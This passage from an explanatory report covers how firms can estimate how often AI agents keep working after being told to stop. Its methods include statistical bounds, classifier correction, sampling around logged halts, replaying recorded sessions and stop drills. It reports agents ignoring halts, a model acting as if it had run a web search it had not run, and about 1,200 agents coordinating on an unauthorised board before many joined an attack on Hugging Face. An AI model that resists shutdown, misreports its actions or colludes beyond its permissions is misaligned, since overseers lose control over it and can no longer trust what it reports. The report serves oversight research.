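The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. With 100,000 clean turns, the limit is about 0.003%. If 500 battery agents each take a turn every hour, they take 4.38 million turns a year, so a rate just under the limit would mean about 130 conflicts a year.

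The same rule applies to the conditional rate, where samples are much smaller. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) points out that ten clean trials can't distinguish an agent that fails a quarter of the time from one that never fails.

Drug regulators use this "rule of three" when a suspected side effect doesn't appear in a trial. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance advises against estimating a side effect's frequency from the reports that doctors and patients happen to send in. Public reports of agents that ignored an order are likewise a poor basis for estimating how often agents do so.

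*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thorough the search was before interpreting a count of zero. If a firm's search would catch only half of its conflicts, the upper limit on their frequency doubles from 3/n to 6/n.

Cases also have to be independent, and agents' turns often aren't. If 500 agents each take one turn an hour and any halt would reach all of them, 100,000 turns count as only 200 independent cases, one for each hour, and the upper limit rises from 0.003% to about 1.5%. Sessions by the same person probably resemble each other too, though this is a milder problem. Anthropic's study of about 400,000 coding sessions, for example, drew on about 235,000 people.

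Published zero results often lack the details needed to apply the rule. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero and near-zero results reported by AI developers. One came from repeated attempts at a single task, which are not independent trials of many tasks. When a report gives 0% without the denominator or how the figure was rounded, readers can't tell whether the count was zero.

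*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) shows that a clean result is less informative when the event is rarer. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000, a test of 520 cases has a 59% chance of finding nothing. If the rate is half that, the chance is 77%, so a clean result is only weak evidence for the lower rate. For a clean result to be twice as likely under the lower rate as under the higher one, the test would need almost 1,400 cases, or about ten times as many if both rates were ten times lower.

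### Why a classifier mostly finds false alarms

A million turns is too many to read by hand, so a firm might have a model label them. Suppose 100 of the turns contain a conflict, and the model catches 95% of those but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag 95 turns with a conflict and about 10,000 without one, so fewer than 1% of its flags would be correct.

Real detectors have the same difficulty. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tested detectors of agents under an attacker's control. One scored 0.879 on a common scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When 2% of runs were attacks, it raised about 12 false alerts for every true one. If 0.1% of runs were attacks, only 0.4% of its alerts would be right.

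The share of correct alerts also depended on the kind of harmless run. At the 2% rate, it was about 12% when every harmless run was ordinary, but only about 4% when every harmless run resembled an attack. A classifier for halts could similarly be misled by messages such as "stop, use the other file", which redirect the agent instead of ending its task. These messages are common in coding, so testing the classifier on sessions with few of them would overstate its accuracy.

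A firm that knows its classifier's error rates can correct the total without knowing which flags are wrong:

true rate = (share flagged − f) / (r − f)

Here r is the share of real conflicts that the classifier catches, and f is the share of other turns that it wrongly flags. In the example, it flags 1.0094% of turns, so the corrected rate is (1.0094% − 1%) / (95% − 1%), or 0.01%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the same formula for models that grade other models' answers, with confidence intervals that allow for errors in r and f.

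When conflicts are this rare, however, the correction is too sensitive to errors in f to be usable. If f is really 1%, the estimate would be about 12 times too high if the firm put f at 0.9%, and negative if it put f at 1.1%. To estimate the rate to within about half its value, the firm would have to check the classifier against about 15 million turns known to contain no conflict.

### Sampling around logged halts

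The firm can find conflicts far more efficiently by looking where they are likely. The harness already logs stop commands, cancelled jobs and revoked permissions. It also logs messages that arrive while an agent is working, some of which will be orders to stop. The firm can review most turns with these events and a small random share of the rest, then weight each conflict it finds to account for the turns it skipped.

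| Turns | Number | Share reviewed | Conflicts found | Weight | Estimated conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a logged halt | 2,000 | All | 80 | 1 | 80 |
| With a new message but no logged halt | 20,000 | 1 in 10 | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| All others | 978,000 | 1 in 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

These invented figures again give 100 conflicts in a million turns, but the firm has to review only 13,780. The classifier is also much more useful on the turns with a logged halt, because 4% of them contain a conflict. It would catch 76 of the 80 conflicts and raise about 19 false alarms, so 80% of its flags would be right.

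The estimate is still uncertain. Finding two conflicts among the reviewed turns with a new message is consistent with about 2 to 72 in that whole group. The review found no conflicts in 9,780 of the remaining turns, but the remaining turns as a whole could still contain up to about 300, three times the estimated total. Some of these could involve an order that arrived before the turn began and was still in force, or an order inside a command's output. The firm could search for both kinds of order and move any matching turns into a group for closer review.

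A person also has to check every remaining turn that the classifier flags. Without this check, a classifier with a 1% error rate would wrongly flag about 98 of the 9,780 turns, and each would count as 100 conflicts.

Pinterest uses this approach to measure how often people see content that breaks its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a daily sample that favours widely viewed and risky-looking posts but gives every eligible post some chance of selection. For the same number of labels, it contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as a sample weighted only by views. The measured rates correlated only weakly with confirmed reports from users, which is another reason not to use public complaints about agents to estimate how often conflicts occur.

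### Replaying real conversations

Once a firm has a sample of real halts, it can test how a new model would respond to them. OpenAI's July 2026 study of deployment simulation, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, provides a method:

1. Take a random sample of users' messages from recent conversations.
2. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete everything after it.
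3. Have the new model write the next reply.
4. Use another model to grade the replies for misbehaviour.
5. After release, grade real replies in the same way and compare the rates.

The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four versions of ChatGPT. Across 60 comparisons, the predicted and actual rates of misbehaviour had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This strong correlation partly reflects the wide differences between common and rare kinds. For GPT-5.4, the predictions were no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's, though they did better for most of the behaviours whose rates changed substantially.

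GPT-5.4 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The researchers attribute most of the error to differences between the simulation and the real product. Such differences could matter even more for agents, because what they do next depends on their tools' results.

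The main data also exclude conversations from the API, ChatGPT Enterprise and the coding agent Codex, where trading, energy and publishing agents would mostly be found. In a separate test, the researchers used about 120,000 Codex sessions by OpenAI's own staff, with another model simulating the tools. When that model had a copy of the code, examples of earlier tool results and other aids, a judge comparing a real run with a simulated one mistook the simulated run for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to chance. Without the aids, the figure was 11.6%.

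To adapt the method to halts, a firm would start with recorded sessions that contain an instruction to halt and cut each session just after the model received the instruction. The new model would write the next step, and a grader would record whether it stopped, asked for more time or carried on. The firm would have to simulate the tools, because otherwise a model that carried on could place real orders.

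This would improve on the laboratory tests in which Biyani and colleagues inserted the same six orders into every session, because the wording, timing and mix of halts would match the firm's own. It might also look less like a test to the model. In OpenAI's study, a detector classed about 5% of real conversations and at least 98.9% of conventional evaluations as tests. The simulated conversations scored close to the real ones.

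A random sample of all conversations would contain few halts. If one in 10,000 conversations contained a conflict, a sample of 1.3 million would contain about 130, and a model that failed to stop in 1% of them would fail about once. Drawing the sessions from logged halts would be better.

Replaying recorded conflicts with a new model gives a rate that is conditional on a conflict occurring. The exposure rate, which is how often conflicts occur, still comes from counting them in the original records, and it may be different for the new model. For example, a faster model would finish more tasks before a halt arrived.

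If the new model almost never fails to stop, even thousands of replays may include no failures. Recent methods for estimating rare events alter the model so that it fails more often, sample from the altered model, and then calculate how often the original would fail. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, estimated probabilities as low as one in a billion on two small models. For their main type of event, at probabilities below one in 10 million, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, estimated rates of coding failures as low as about one in 100,000 from roughly 1,000 labelled runs, and 37 of their 41 estimates were within a factor of three of direct counts. Both methods need access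 to the model's internal probabilities and start from prompts that the researcher supplies, so they could estimate how often a model would ignore a particular order to stop, but not how often anyone would send that order. Neither study tested whether agents obey halts.

### Stop drills

A firm can also test its agents by halting them during real work. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* calls this a stand-down drill. The firm tells an agent to stop, then checks that it has stopped acting and can no longer access any systems.

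The article recommends drills with teams of agents, because tests of single agents can miss what a group can do. It cites a METR investigation of a July incident in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to work separately exchanged messages on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them then took part in an attack on Hugging Face's systems.

The firm should record separately whether the model stopped after reading the order to halt and whether the harness cut off its access. If the firm sends the order and cuts off access at the same time, the agent will count as having stopped even if the model would have carried on. The firm could instead send the order first and cut off access a few seconds later, provided the agent couldn't do serious damage in between.

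Drills measure the conditional rate with the firm's own models, tools and permissions. Like laboratory tests, they can't show how often real halts occur. The firm should label drills in its records so that nobody counts them as real halts.

Drills at random times can supply some of the other factors in the exposure formula. In the earlier invented example, one halt in 60 produced a conflict. If those halts came at random times, the agent would be at work during about 100 of 300 random drills. It would learn of the order in time in 50 of those, stopping would keep it from finishing the task in 10 of the 50, and it would be able to carry on in 5 of the 10. The firm could multiply this rate of 1 in 60 by the number of real halts in its records each year to estimate its yearly conflicts. This would work only for halts whose timing doesn't depend on what the agent is doing, such as those caused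 by outside events.

Five conflicts are too few to measure the conditional rate. Even if the agent stopped every time, its true failure rate could be as high as 45%. To measure it, the firm should hold drills when the agent is busy, has something to lose by stopping and is able to carry on. If there were no failures in 300 independent drills, the upper limit would be about 1%. Sending the same message to 300 copies of one agent on the same morning would give much weaker evidence.

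The most informative drills are also the most expensive, because the agent has to lose something by stopping. A firm is unlikely to abandon a large share order just to test its agent. It could run drills on small orders, but the results might not apply to large ones. It could also lift the halt after a few minutes, but an agent that can read records of earlier drills might then expect every halt to be short.

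### Who holds the records

The necessary records may be split between organisations. An exchange or grid operator has a record of the halt but not of the agent's task. A model developer has the text sent to its model but may not know what the customer's software did with the reply. The firm that runs the agent is usually best placed to combine records of the task, the order to stop, the agent's permissions and what the agent did next.

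Anthropic's study of agent autonomy shows the limits of what a developer can see. The company can't link customers' API requests into sessions or tell whether a person reviews an agent's work after it leaves the API. To protect privacy, it also excluded groups of actions that involved too few tool calls or customers, which might remove cases as rare as an agent being halted in the middle of a share order.

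Outside researchers have had some access to production records. Anthropic's *enabling independent research* describes a pilot in which teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR studied about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. The teams wrote questions, which Claude answered for each conversation, and they received only the categories and the percentage of conversations in each. If one conversation in 10,000 contained a conflict, the sample would include about 25 such conversations.

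Those 25 would be hard to identify reliably. A question such as "Did the user stop the agent?" would mix halts with corrections, and the researchers could not read the conversations to find the mistakes. The teams tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats, but some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude's data. Privacy reviews also made it impractical to revise the questions repeatedly.

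The researchers could publish findings that were inconvenient for Anthropic, but the company kept the right to review their work for accuracy, privacy, confidential information and details that could help people misuse its models. In each study, Anthropic altered or removed less than 5% of the categories because they described how users had got around its safeguards. A category describing how agents got around a halt might raise similar concerns.

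Companies also have commercial reasons to keep rates private. Pinterest published how much its sampling improved but withheld the actual rates for sensitive policies. A trading firm might worry that its halt records would reveal its customers or strategy. But companies can still publish useful figures, as OpenAI did when it reported misbehaviour rates per 100,000 replies for ChatGPT.

Lin and colleagues write that the organisation with the best data is often the least independent, because it has the most to gain from a favourable result. They suggest outside audits and controlled access to the data. An operator could publish how many halts met each of the five conditions, how often its agents carried on, and how many turns, tasks and hours they worked. An auditor could then check a random sample of the records, including turns with no logged halt, without making any conversation or order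 public.
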